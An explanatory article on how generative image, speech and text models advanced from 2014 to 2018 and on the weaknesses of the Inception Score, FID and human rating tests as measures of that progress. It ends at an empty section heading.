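# How fast generative AI progressed between 2014 and 2018, and how to measure the rate of capability change

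## Generative models from 2014 to 2018, and what a rate of progress is

A generative model is a program trained on examples to produce new images, sound or text that resemble them. Between 2014 and 2018, generated images went from small grey blurs to portraits that many people took for photographs, and synthetic speech and machine-written text also improved. How this progress can be measured depends partly on the type of model, because only some types assign a probability to an image outside their training data.

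All the models below are neural networks, which are layered programs with up to many millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters in small steps, each in the direction (the gradient) that improves some numerical objective. The training examples are treated as samples from a probability distribution in which a few arrangements of pixels are likely and nearly all others are unlikely. The model has to approximate that distribution. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) describes two ways to do this. One is to write a formula for the probability of any example and tune it to make the training examples as likely as possible. The other is to train a function that turns random numbers directly into samples, without using such a formula.

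### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN (generative adversarial network) skips the formula. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set two networks against each other. The generator $G$ takes random noise $z$ and outputs an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image came from the training data. Both networks train on a single quantity:

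$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The sum is large when $D$ outputs high values for real images and low values for generated ones, so training adjusts $D$ to raise the sum and $G$ to lower it. The paper compares $G$ to counterfeiters and $D$ to police, who each improve in response to the other.

Each round of training draws a batch of real images and a batch of noise, then updates $D$ once and $G$ once. Training stalls early on because, while the generated images are poor, $D$ rejects them with near certainty, so $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is almost flat and $G$ receives hardly any gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same fixed point but gives much stronger gradients early in training.

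They also proved that the game's optimum is a generator that reproduces the data distribution exactly, with $D = 1/2$ everywhere. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_g$ is the distribution of generated images. Substituting this into the objective gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the gap between two distributions that is zero only when they coincide. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its best response at every step, and neither assumption holds in practice. A common failure is collapse, where many different noise inputs yield the same image.

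Two features of this design make progress hard to record. A GAN contains no explicit probability for a given image, so researchers cannot directly check how likely it makes a held-out photograph. Its training objective does not reliably measure progress either. As the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs explains, each network's cost depends on the other network's parameters, which its own training cannot change, so training is a game rather than an optimisation problem. If the discriminator's output stays at one half, the generator may be perfect or the discriminator may be weak. Wang, She and Ward (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks in Computer Vision*, identify training and evaluation as the two main problems with GANs. For evaluation, researchers turned to automatic image scores.

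Much of the GAN research of the next four years focused on training. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried many designs and found a set of rules that kept training stable in most settings. Their DCGAN relied on convolutions (small filters that slide across the image), dropped most fully connected layers, and rescaled the signals inside both networks. Arjovsky and colleagues changed the training objective. They gave the example of distributions on two parallel lines a distance $\theta$ apart. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same at every distance until the lines touch, so it doesn't indicate which way to move them. The earth-mover distance, which measures how much mass must move and how far to turn one distribution into the other, is $|\theta|$, so it shrinks steadily as the lines get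 closer. Their discriminator estimates that distance, and the estimate tracked the visible quality of the samples, unlike the original GAN objective.

High resolution was a separate obstacle, since fine detail makes generated images easier to tell from real ones. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, began training at 4×4 pixels and added layers until the output reached 1024×1024. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, built BigGAN largely by scaling up. It had two to four times the parameters of earlier models, used eight times as many images per training step, and was trained on 128 to 512 cores of Google's specialised chips. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced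 StyleGAN, which redesigned the generator but kept the discriminator and the objective unchanged. StyleGAN passes the random input through a small separate network and then uses it to set the strength of features at every layer, instead of feeding it in at the bottom of the generator. Separate noise supplies details such as the placement of hairs. The new generator had 26.2 million parameters, compared with 23.1 million in the old one. Methods and computing both advanced in these years, but not at the same pace.

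### Variational autoencoders

The variational autoencoder is slightly older. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, pair an encoder, which maps an image $x$ to a range of plausible short codes $z$, with a decoder, which maps a code back to a distribution over images. To generate, one draws a random code and runs the decoder. The probability of an image is an average over every possible code, and that average is too expensive to compute, so training raises a lower bound on it:

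$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{KL}(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z))$$

The expectation rewards codes that let the decoder rebuild the image. The subtracted term penalises an encoder whose codes stray from the standard bell curve, so that a random draw from the curve still decodes to something sensible. A random draw in the middle of the network would block the gradient, so Kingma and Welling write the code as $z = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where the random $\epsilon$ is drawn outside the network. The gradient can then pass through $\mu$ and $\sigma$.

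These models train easily, but their samples tended to blur, as Radford and colleagues noted in 2015. They also called the first GAN's images "noisy and incomprehensible". Arjovsky and colleagues blame the blur on the noise that likelihood-based training has to add around each output so that every real image gets some probability. They cite a case where the best noise level was about 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is large. They add that researchers report likelihoods with this noise but print samples without it, so the likelihoods and the samples come from two different models.

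### Models that predict one piece at a time

An autoregressive model puts the pieces of an image, recording or text in order and predicts each from those before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Multiplying the predictions gives the exact probability of any example, so the model can be scored directly on a held-out test set. But generation is slow. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (van den Oord, Kalchbrenner and Kavukcuoglu, 2016) describes PixelRNN, a network that moves row by row from the top left and chooses among 256 values for each pixel's red, then green, then blue. The predictions run in parallel during training, when every pixel is already known, but generating a 64×64 image takes 12,288 predictions one after another.

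Sound is harder to model because it has 16,000 or more values per second. *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) uses convolutions that cover only past values and skip inputs, with the spacing doubling at each layer from 1 to 512, so that ten layers span 1,024 values. Several such stacks together reached back about 300 milliseconds, or two or three speech sounds. Without a text to read, the model produced smooth, well-intonated speech made of non-existent words. *WaveNet* attributes the incoherence partly to that short reach.

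Reach was also the difficulty with text. The standard tool in 2014 was the recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step and carries a state forward, usually in the form of an LSTM (long short-term memory). An LSTM keeps a memory cell $c$ and updates it through gates, numbers between 0 and 1:

$$c_i = f_i \odot c_{i-1} + g_i \odot \tilde{c}_i, \qquad h_i = o_i \odot \tanh(c_i)$$

Here $f_i$ sets how much old content stays, $g_i$ sets how much new content $\tilde{c}_i$ enters, and $o_i$ sets how much passes on as output $h_i$. The gates let information persist over many steps. But step 500 can't be computed until step 499 is finished, which leaves parallel hardware idle.

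Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence. In their Transformer each position in the text produces three vectors, a query, a key and a value, and the central operation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^T$ compares every query with every key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector, keeps the results from growing so large that the gradients vanish. The softmax then turns them into weights that sum to one, and the output at each position is the weighted average of the values. Any two words are now one step apart, and the model can process all positions at once, though the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A mask hides later words during training, and the model still generates text one piece at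 a time.

The first Transformer translated sentences. GPT, which OpenAI released in 2018, used only the decoder half of that design, which generates text. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues trained a twelve-layer model to predict the next piece of text in over 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned it separately for different language tests. They chose the Transformer because earlier attempts had used LSTMs, which limited them to short-range prediction.

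| Date | System | Kind | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | First GAN | GAN | Digits, small faces, small photographs |
| November 2015 | DCGAN | GAN | Bedrooms at 64×64 pixels, faces |
| January 2016 | PixelRNN | One pixel at a time | Photographs up to 64×64 |
| September 2016 | WaveNet | One sound value at a time | Speech, music |
| January 2017 | Wasserstein GAN | GAN | Bedrooms at 64×64 |
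| June 2017 | Transformer | One piece of text at a time | Translations |
| October 2017 | Progressive GAN | GAN | Faces at 1024×1024 |
| June 2018 | GPT | One piece of text at a time | English prose |
| September 2018 | BigGAN | GAN | Photographs of many kinds, up to 512×512 |
| December 2018 | StyleGAN | GAN | Faces at 1024×1024 |

### What "fast progress" can mean

Ian Goodfellow once shared on Twitter a row of faces generated by five successive GANs, from the 2014 original to StyleGAN. *Generative Adversarial Networks for Image and Video Synthesis* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reprints it to illustrate the field's progress. The improvement is obvious, but the row doesn't measure its rate, and discussions of "fast progress" in this period tend to conflate four things.

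A rate of progress is the change in capability, score or resources divided by the time it took. Capability is what a system can do, such as producing a convincing portrait of a person who doesn't exist. A score is a proxy for capability, usually measured on a benchmark, a fixed dataset and scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. The score can rise without any improvement in capability, and Brock and colleagues used the standard image scores only as "approximate measures of sample quality". Resources are data, people's time, and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Capability, score and resources can each grow at a different pace, so the claim that image generation got ten times better in a year has no definite meaning unless the quantity measured, the scale and the resources used are specified.

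The measured rate of progress depends on which kinds of images are compared, because progress was uneven across subjects. Progressive GAN was producing megapixel faces in October 2017. Eleven months later, Brock and colleagues still described generating sharp, varied images across ImageNet's thousand categories of photographs as "an elusive goal". A rate based on faces would have overstated progress in image generation as a whole.

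The measured rate of progress depends heavily on the scale chosen. Resolution, for example, can be measured without judging image quality. From DCGAN's bedrooms to Progressive GAN's faces, the side of the image grew 16-fold in 23 months and the number of pixels 256-fold. Neither increased over the next 14 months, up to StyleGAN, although Karras and colleagues reported considerably better images. The earlier increase was also partly due to better data. The usual datasets were too coarse for training at that size, so Karras and colleagues had to assemble a sharper set of celebrity faces.

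Some of the visible difference between the images in the 2014 GAN paper and the faces in the StyleGAN paper comes from how the images were sampled. Goodfellow and colleagues printed random draws from their 2014 model. The StyleGAN faces are also uncurated, but they were generated with truncation, which means sampling only near a generator's typical inputs and gives cleaner, less varied pictures.

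The Transformer paper is unusually explicit for its time about training compute. It lists compute beside translation quality and estimates it by multiplying training time, number of processors and the sustained speed of each. The large model trained for 3.5 days on eight processors at 9.5 trillion operations per second each, or about $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations in total. On English-to-German translation, it scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier entry in the paper's comparison, a combination of several models, scored 26.36 with $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ operations. The small Transformer scored 27.3 with $3.3 \times 10^{18}$.

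So the same advance can be reported as a gain of two points, or as a gain of one point with less than a twentieth of the compute, and anyone quoting a rate has to choose between them. The compute figures cover only the final training runs. They leave out the operations used for the "countless model variants" that one of the eight authors evaluated, according to the paper's note on contributions.

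## Automatic scores for generated images

A GAN assigns no probability to a held-out photograph, and its training objective does not track image quality, so researchers comparing two GANs had to evaluate the images they generated. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues first tried paid annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The results varied with the task's set-up and the annotators' motivation, and changed drastically once annotators received feedback on their mistakes. The paper therefore proposed evaluating images automatically with Inception, a neural network already trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's thousand categories. The two scores that became standard, the Inception Score and the FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), both summarise how this network responds to generated images.

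### The Inception Score

For an image $x$, Inception outputs $p(y|x)$, a probability for each label $y$. A clear picture of one object should put most of that probability on a single label. A generator with varied output should also spread its images over many labels, so the average of $p(y|x)$ over all its images, written $p(y)$, should be nearly flat. The score combines the two requirements:

$$\text{IS} = \exp\big(\mathbb{E}_x[\text{KL}(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y))]\big), \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

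The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The score is therefore high when the label distributions of individual images differ sharply from the average distribution.

Suppose the classifier has only two labels, cat and dog, and the generator makes half cats and half dogs. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90% for each image, then $p(y|x)$ is (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), and the average is (0.5, 0.5). Each image contributes $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368$, and the score is $e^{0.368} \approx 1.44$. With complete confidence, the score would be 2, the number of labels. The score falls to 1 if the images are so blurred that the classifier gives both labels equal probability for all of them, or if the generator makes only cats, because $p(y|x)$ for every image then matches the average.

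Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, showed that the logarithm of the score is a familiar quantity. Writing out the expectation gives

$$\ln \text{IS} = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = I(x;y) = H(y) - H(y|x)$$

where $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before seeing an image, and $H(y|x)$ is the average uncertainty left afterwards. The difference is the information that an image carries about its label. In the cat and dog example it is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$, or about half a bit. Since entropy is never negative and a thousand equally likely labels have entropy $\ln 1000$, the score must lie between 1 and 1,000.

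The exponential is there only to make the values easier to compare, but it changes how large a gain looks. A score of 52.5 corresponds to about 5.7 bits per image and a score of 166.5 to about 7.4 bits, so a threefold rise in the score is a gain of about 1.7 bits. The maximum is just below 10 bits.

Some evidence suggested that the score tracked human judgment. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, annotators shown an even mix of real and generated images sorted 78.7% correctly. When Salimans and colleagues kept only the top 1% of samples by Inception Score, the figure fell to 71.4%, so the selected images were somewhat harder to tell from real ones. Models that had partly collapsed also scored low. Salimans and colleagues still recommended the score only as a "rough guide" for models trained on an objective other than the score itself.

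A model that matched the data perfectly would not get the highest possible score. Barratt and Sharma gave a one-dimensional example with two classes of data, drawn from overlapping bell curves centred on −1 and 1. The highest-scoring generator outputs only plus and minus infinity, where the class is certain. The true data score lower because some points lie in the overlap.

### The Fréchet Inception Distance

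The formula for the Inception Score contains nothing about the images that the generator is supposed to imitate. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, added that comparison. They ran all the training images through Inception and recorded the output of its last pooling layer, a list of 2,048 numbers that describe visual features. They did the same with 50,000 generated images. Each set of lists has a mean ($m_w$ for real images, $m$ for generated ones) and a covariance matrix ($C_w$ and $C$), which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Treating both sets as Gaussians, or bell curves in many dimensions, gives

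$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(m - m_w)^2 + (\sigma - \sigma_w)^2$, the squared gap between the means plus the squared gap between the standard deviations. If the real images have mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and the generated ones have mean 4 and standard deviation 1, the FID is $1 + 1 = 2$. A collapsed generator that repeats one perfectly average image has mean 5 and standard deviation 0, and so an FID of 4. Lack of variety therefore counts against a model even when each image looks right.

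FID compares only means and covariances. Suppose it used a single feature, whose values in real images followed a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 2. A generator that produced only the values 3 and 7, equally often, would have the same mean and standard deviation, so its FID would be zero despite the different distribution.

To test the FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of celebrity faces in six ways: noise, blur, black rectangles, swirling, random black and white pixels, and the replacement of up to three quarters of the faces with ImageNet pictures. The FID rose steadily with each type of damage. They also converted the Inception Score into a distance that should have risen too, but it fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, fell. The Inception Score rewards variety across ImageNet's categories, so faces are a hard case for it. These tests used artificial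 damage, not people's ratings of competing generators, although the paper also calls the FID consistent with human judgment.

FID scores can be compared only within a single dataset. With the same training method, the DCGAN design scored 12.5 on celebrity faces, 36.9 on CIFAR-10 and 57.5 on bedrooms.

### The records on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has the longest run of published scores in this period. The table marks which models received class labels during training, because this makes a large difference to the scores.

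| Date of model | Model | Labels | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | DCGAN | No | 6.64 | 37.7 |
| June 2016 | Salimans and colleagues | Yes | 8.09 | – |
| October 2016 | AC-GAN | Yes | 8.25 | – |
| April 2017 | WGAN-GP | No | 7.86 | 29.3 |
| February 2018 | SN-GAN | No | 8.22 | 21.7 |
| September 2018 | BigGAN | Yes | 9.22 | 14.73 |
| – | Real images | – | 11.24 | 7.8 |

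*Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (Odena, Olah and Shlens, 2016) introduced AC-GAN, whose discriminator predicts each image's class as well as whether it is real or generated. AC-GAN's score of 8.25 is the best from 27 training settings. Odena and colleagues chose the best setting using 50,000 images, then reported its score on 25,000 new ones so that lucky samples would not inflate the result.

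WGAN-GP is a Wasserstein GAN with a penalty that keeps the discriminator's output from changing too steeply. SN-GAN does this with spectral normalisation instead, which divides each layer's weights by the largest factor by which that layer can stretch its input. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and is also the source of the Inception Scores for DCGAN, WGAN-GP and real images. The FIDs for DCGAN and WGAN-GP come from separate runs by Heusel and colleagues, who lowered them to 36.9 and 24.8 by giving the generator and discriminator different learning rates.

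The Inception Score rose from 6.64 to 8.22 in 27 months for models that didn't use labels, and from 8.09 to 9.22, also in 27 months, for models that did. Progress appears to stop between October 2016 and February 2018 only when the two groups are read together in the Inception Score column. Neither group reached the 11.24 of real images.

### The records on ImageNet

ImageNet was much harder, because a single model had to cover a thousand kinds of object. In June 2016 Salimans and colleagues generated 128×128 images that had fur, eyes and noses, but not in the right places. AC-GAN's samples four months later were more coherent, but Odena and colleagues needed 100 separate models to make them, each trained on only ten classes. They measured how often Inception assigned a generated image to its intended class, and gave no Inception Score for ImageNet. Inception chose the intended class for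 10.1% of the generated images, against 81% of real images at that size. The figure fell to 5.0% when they shrank the generated images to 32×32, so the extra pixels did carry information, though little compared with those of a real photograph.

| Date of result | Model | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | AC-GAN, 100 models | – | – |
| February 2018 | AC-GAN, rerun as one model | 28.5 | – |
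| February 2018 | SN-GAN with projection | 36.8 | 27.62 |
| May 2018 | SAGAN | 52.52 | 18.65 |
| September 2018 | BigGAN, truncated | 166.3 | 9.6 |
| Later revision | BigGAN-deep, truncated | 166.5 | 7.4 |
| – | Real validation images | 166 | – |
| – | Real training images | 233 | – |

The AC-GAN score of 28.5 comes from *cGANs with Projection Discriminator*, in which Miyato and Koyama (2018) reran the method as a single model for all thousand classes. Every ImageNet score in the table for a generated image therefore dates from 2018 or later, so the series has no 2016 starting point. The rise from 28.5 to 166.3 took about seven months.

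Miyato and Koyama changed how the discriminator uses the label. Their design multiplies the image's features by a learned list of numbers for the labeled class and adds the result to the discriminator's output, instead of appending the label to the features. The model scored 29.7 after 450,000 training steps and 36.8 after 850,000, so much of the score in the table comes from longer training. The SAGAN paper reports the FID of 27.62 as the previous record.

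Zhang, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) introduced SAGAN in *Self-Attention Generative Adversarial Networks*. They observed that earlier models drew dogs with realistic fur but often without clearly separate feet, and attributed this to convolutions, which relate only neighbouring pixels. Their model adds attention, the operation at the core of the Transformer, so that details in one part of an image can depend on distant parts. A variant with attention at a coarser layer had a slightly worse Inception Score (51.43) than the record-setting version but a slightly better FID (18.28).

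### How truncation lifted BigGAN's score

BigGAN more than tripled SAGAN's Inception Score, and a large part of the increase came from how Brock and colleagues sampled the finished model. During training, they drew each entry of the random input from a standard normal distribution. For the headline results, they also redrew any entry whose magnitude exceeded a threshold. This method, called truncation, produces cleaner images but somewhat less variety, without changing the generator.

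| Sampling | BigGAN: Inception Score | BigGAN: FID | BigGAN-deep: Inception Score | BigGAN-deep: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 98.8 | 8.7 | 124.5 | 5.7 |
| Set to match validation images | 166.3 | 9.6 | 166.5 | 7.4 |
| Set for the highest Inception Score | 206 | 25 | 253 | 25 |

The original BigGAN's Inception Score was 114 points higher than SAGAN's, and truncation accounts for 68 of those points. For BigGAN-deep, a model four times deeper that the researchers added when they revised the paper, truncation accounts for 42 of the 114 points. In bits, truncation accounts for a smaller share of the original BigGAN's gain, a little under half. The untruncated BigGAN was still a large advance, nearly doubling SAGAN's Inception Score and more than halving its FID.

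The two scores react differently because the Inception Score does not penalise sameness within a class. BigGAN is given the class to draw, which guarantees variety across labels, so a set of a thousand good images, one per class, would score very well. The FID does penalise the loss of variety. Mild truncation improved the original BigGAN's FID from 8.7 to 7.7, since cleaner images also have features closer to those of real images, but stronger truncation made it worse. At the headline setting, both models had a worse FID than with no truncation.

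Brock and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how to compare a model with an adjustable trade-off to earlier ones, and reported several settings along with full curves. For the headline result, they chose the setting at which the generated images match the Inception Score of ImageNet's validation photographs, which is 166. Because the setting was chosen to produce this match, the model's score of 166.5 doesn't show whether its images are as realistic as photographs.

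The paper's introduction compares earlier work with a different figure for real data, 233, which is the score of the training photographs. Inception was trained on those same photographs and classifies them with unusual confidence, which raises the score. The validation photographs are the fairer reference because Inception was not trained on them. With enough truncation, BigGAN-deep reaches 253, higher than both sets of real photographs, but its FID rises to 25, which is worse than SAGAN's.

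The Inception Score had the same problem in Miyato and Koyama's earlier rerun of AC-GAN, for which they also calculated FID separately within each class. AC-GAN's Inception Score peaked at 28.5 after 80,000 training steps, close to the 29.7 that their own model reached after 450,000, but its average within-class FID was 260, compared with 103 for their model. By the end of training, AC-GAN could produce only one image for most classes.

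### Sample size

Both scores depend on how many images go into them. Heusel and colleagues showed that the Inception Score can't exceed the number of images. For a single image it is always 1, since that image is its own average. With a few more images, the average still resembles the individual images too closely, so the score is too low. Salimans and colleagues therefore recommended 50,000 images. The usual procedure splits these into ten groups of 5,000, each with only about five images per ImageNet category, and averages the ten scores. Barratt and Sharma found that the number of groups affects the result. One set of 50,000 images scored 9.91 as a single group and 9.81 in twenty groups.

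That shift is small, but published scores for real photographs differ by much more. Barratt and Sharma scored ImageNet's validation images at 63 to 66, while Brock and colleagues got 166 at 128×128 pixels and 234 at 256×256. The order of the images may explain the difference. If they enter the calculation class by class, each group of 5,000 contains only about 100 categories, which would limit its score to roughly 100 or less.

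The FID is biased in the other direction. Two samples from the same source never have exactly the same mean, and because the formula squares the difference, these errors add up instead of cancelling. For one feature with standard deviation $\sigma$ and $n$ images in each sample, the expected squared gap between the means is $2\sigma^2/n$. This is tiny at 50,000 images, but the FID sums it over 2,048 features, and the covariances add more error. Small samples therefore make a model look worse than it is. This is one reason not to compare Miyato and Koyama's within-class FIDs with ordinary ones, since each is computed from only about 1,300 real photographs and 5,000 generated images.

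Even real images do not score zero. Miyato and colleagues list an FID of 7.8 for real CIFAR-10 images. A model's FID is easier to interpret next to such a figure, if the same procedure produced both. Small differences between models can also be due to chance. Across BigGAN-deep's training runs from different random starting points, FID varied by about 0.3 without truncation and about 0.6 with it. A lead of a few tenths from a single run of each model is therefore weak evidence that one of them is better.

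### Dependence on the classifier

The Inception Score depends on the particular network and weights used to compute it. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with three versions of Inception, whose accuracy on ImageNet ranged only from 75.6% to 77.7%. The scores were 11.24, 9.74 and 10.85. That spread of 1.5 points is larger than the gain from Salimans and colleagues to BigGAN, which was 1.13. Published CIFAR-10 scores therefore show progress only to the extent that every paper used the same version. Miyato and colleagues list 11.24 for real images, which matches the highest of the three scores and suggests that at least these two papers had a version in common.

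Inception, which was trained on ImageNet, is also an odd choice for scoring CIFAR-10 images. CIFAR-10's ten classes include cats, ships and trucks, but the ten labels Inception predicted most often for its images included moving van, threshing machine, hartebeest and milk can. ImageNet divides cats into breeds, so Inception spreads probability over several labels for a clear picture of a cat, as if the picture were ambiguous. Barratt and Sharma found that uncertainty about the label averaged 4.7 bits for a CIFAR-10 image, 2.0 bits for an ImageNet photograph and 6.5 bits for random coloured pixels. By this measure, real CIFAR-10 photographs are closer to noise than to ImageNet photographs. They recommended using the original score only for models trained on ImageNet, and scoring other models with a classifier trained on the same data as the model.

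Brock and colleagues did the latter when they trained BigGAN on 292 million images from the far larger JFT-300M collection. With a classifier trained on that collection, real validation images had an Inception Score of 50.88 and an FID of 1.94. Their largest model got 30.61 and 13.75 without truncation. Its Inception Score can't be compared with SAGAN's higher score on ImageNet, because real photographs also score far lower on this scale.

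Because the Inception Score is computed with a known network, images can also be optimized directly to raise it. Barratt and Sharma took images from a Wasserstein GAN and changed their pixels in tiny steps, each of which raised Inception's confidence in a chosen label, repeating this for all thousand labels. The resulting images scored 900 but looked no more natural than the originals. When they started from random pixels instead, the score reached 986. No one published a record obtained this way, but choosing training settings, stopping points or designs by their Inception Score also favors, more weakly, images that score higher without looking more natural.

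### Memorised images

The Inception Score and the FID can't be used to distinguish a program that has learned to make new pictures from one that stores the training photographs and replays them. The replaying program would get the Inception Score of real data. If it replayed the whole training set, its FID would be exactly zero, the best possible score, because the procedure of Heusel and colleagues uses the training set as the reference.

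Researchers therefore looked for copying separately. Odena and colleagues searched the training set for the images closest to AC-GAN's samples, pixel by pixel, and found no resemblance. They also moved the random input gradually from one sample to another, since a model that had memorised its data might jump abruptly between stored pictures, and saw smooth changes. Brock and colleagues had a more specific reason to check, because BigGAN's discriminator had memorised its training data. It correctly classified more than 98% of the training images as real, but only 50–55% of validation images, which is no better than guessing. Their searches, both by pixels and by the features of other classifiers, found no sign that the generator had memorised the data too. These checks make wholesale copying unlikely, but they are less good at ruling out partial copying. A shifted or recoloured copy can be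 far from its source pixel by pixel, and a search by features misses any similarity those features don't capture.

### Training a classifier on generated images

If a model has learned what ImageNet looks like, its images should be able to replace ImageNet for some practical purpose. *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models* (Ravuri and Vinyals, 2019) tests this by training a classifier only on labelled generated images, then measuring how accurately it classifies real photographs. A generator that produces only front views of dogs can do well on the Inception Score, but a classifier trained only on those images will probably fail to recognise a dog in profile.

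When the classifier was trained on images from BigGAN-deep instead of the original data, its accuracy fell by 27.9% with one guess and 41.6% with five, according to the summary in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021). The same model's Inception Score equals that of validation photographs at the headline setting. The test also showed which classes a model had failed to capture, which can't be seen in a single average over all thousand.

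The result shows that the records of 2018 overstated how much of ImageNet's variety the models had learned. BigGAN's individual pictures may still have been convincing, because a classifier needs the unusual examples of a class as well as the typical ones. Ravuri and Vinyals also tested other kinds of generative model, including variational autoencoders, and found that neither the Inception Score nor the FID predicted the classifier's accuracy. They judged both scores unhelpful for models other than GANs, so the record tables above are a poor basis for comparing GANs with the other families of the period.

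## Whether people could tell generated images and speech from real ones

On 15 January 2019, Ian Goodfellow shared a row of five generated faces on Twitter with the caption "4.5 years of GAN progress on face generation". Mathpix's *Generative Adversarial Networks* reproduces the post with its links to the 2014 GAN paper, DCGAN, a 2016 paper by Liu and Tuzel, Progressive GAN and StyleGAN. Eleven months earlier, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) had printed a shorter version in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, with faces from the first four papers labelled 2014 to 2017, and written that AI systems could now produce images "nearly indistinguishable from photographs".

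The last face in either row could pass for a photograph at a glance, while the grey, smudged face of 2014 could not. But both rows have serious faults as measurements. The models learned from different photographs at different sizes, so part of the visible improvement comes from the training data. The five papers are 17, 7, 16 and 14 months apart, which the evenly spaced pictures don't show. Each row also has only one chosen face per paper, so a viewer can't tell how often the same model produced a twisted ear or a smeared background.

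The rows also cover only one subject, centred portraits. Goodfellow posted another row for class-conditional generation, the task on which Brock and colleagues set their records, where one network generates images of many kinds of object. That row spans just two years. Centred portraits are a well-studied and tractable subject, and Brundage and colleagues themselves warned that rapid progress on the most studied tasks may mean less than it seems, because researchers often choose those tasks for being tractable.

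### Early tests with raters

A more direct test is to show people a mix of real and generated images and ask them which are real. The human error rate is the share of all the images that they label wrongly. Someone who can't see a difference and guesses will be wrong 50% of the time.

Denton, Chintala and colleagues ran an early test of this kind for *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks* (2015). Their model, LAPGAN, starts with a tiny image and enlarges it in steps, with a separate GAN adding detail at each step. Fifteen volunteers saw CIFAR-10 photographs and generated images one at a time. Each image appeared for 50 to 2,000 milliseconds before a grey mask replaced it, and the volunteer then clicked "real" or "generated". Across about 10,000 answers, the volunteers judged around 40% of the images from the best LAPGAN, which used class labels, to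 be real. The figure was 10% or less for the 2014 GAN design and over 90% for real photographs.

The 40% covers only generated images, so it isn't an overall error rate. Averaging it with the volunteers' error rate on real photographs, which was below 10%, gives an overall rate of 20–25%. A year later, the annotators hired by Salimans and colleagues had an error rate within that range, 21.3%, on CIFAR-10. Comparing the published 40% and 21.3% directly would wrongly suggest that GANs had got worse. The similar overall rates don't show that progress had stalled either, because the test conditions differed. Denton and colleagues allowed at most two seconds per image, while the web page used by Salimans and colleagues displayed several images at once and could show annotators which answers were wrong.

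The result also depended on who judged the images. Salimans and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 images with over 95% accuracy. They suggested that the paid annotators did worse because they were less familiar with the dataset or less motivated. On generated handwritten digits, annotators were right only 52.4% of the time, so by mid-2016 digits were already too easy to generate for this test to measure further progress.

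*Stacked Generative Adversarial Networks* (2016) reused the same interface six months later and collected 9,000 votes per model. The error rate was 24.4% for the new model and 15.6% for a DCGAN baseline. The baseline had an Inception Score of 7.16, the model of Salimans and colleagues had 8.09, and the stacked model scored higher than both, so error rate and Inception Score ranked these three models in the same order. But few groups used the same test. *Learning a face space for experiments on human identity* (2018), for example, paired each generated face with a photograph and varied the size from 16 to 64 pixels, using 250 annotators. Error rates from such different set-ups can't be combined into a single series.

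### The HYPE benchmark

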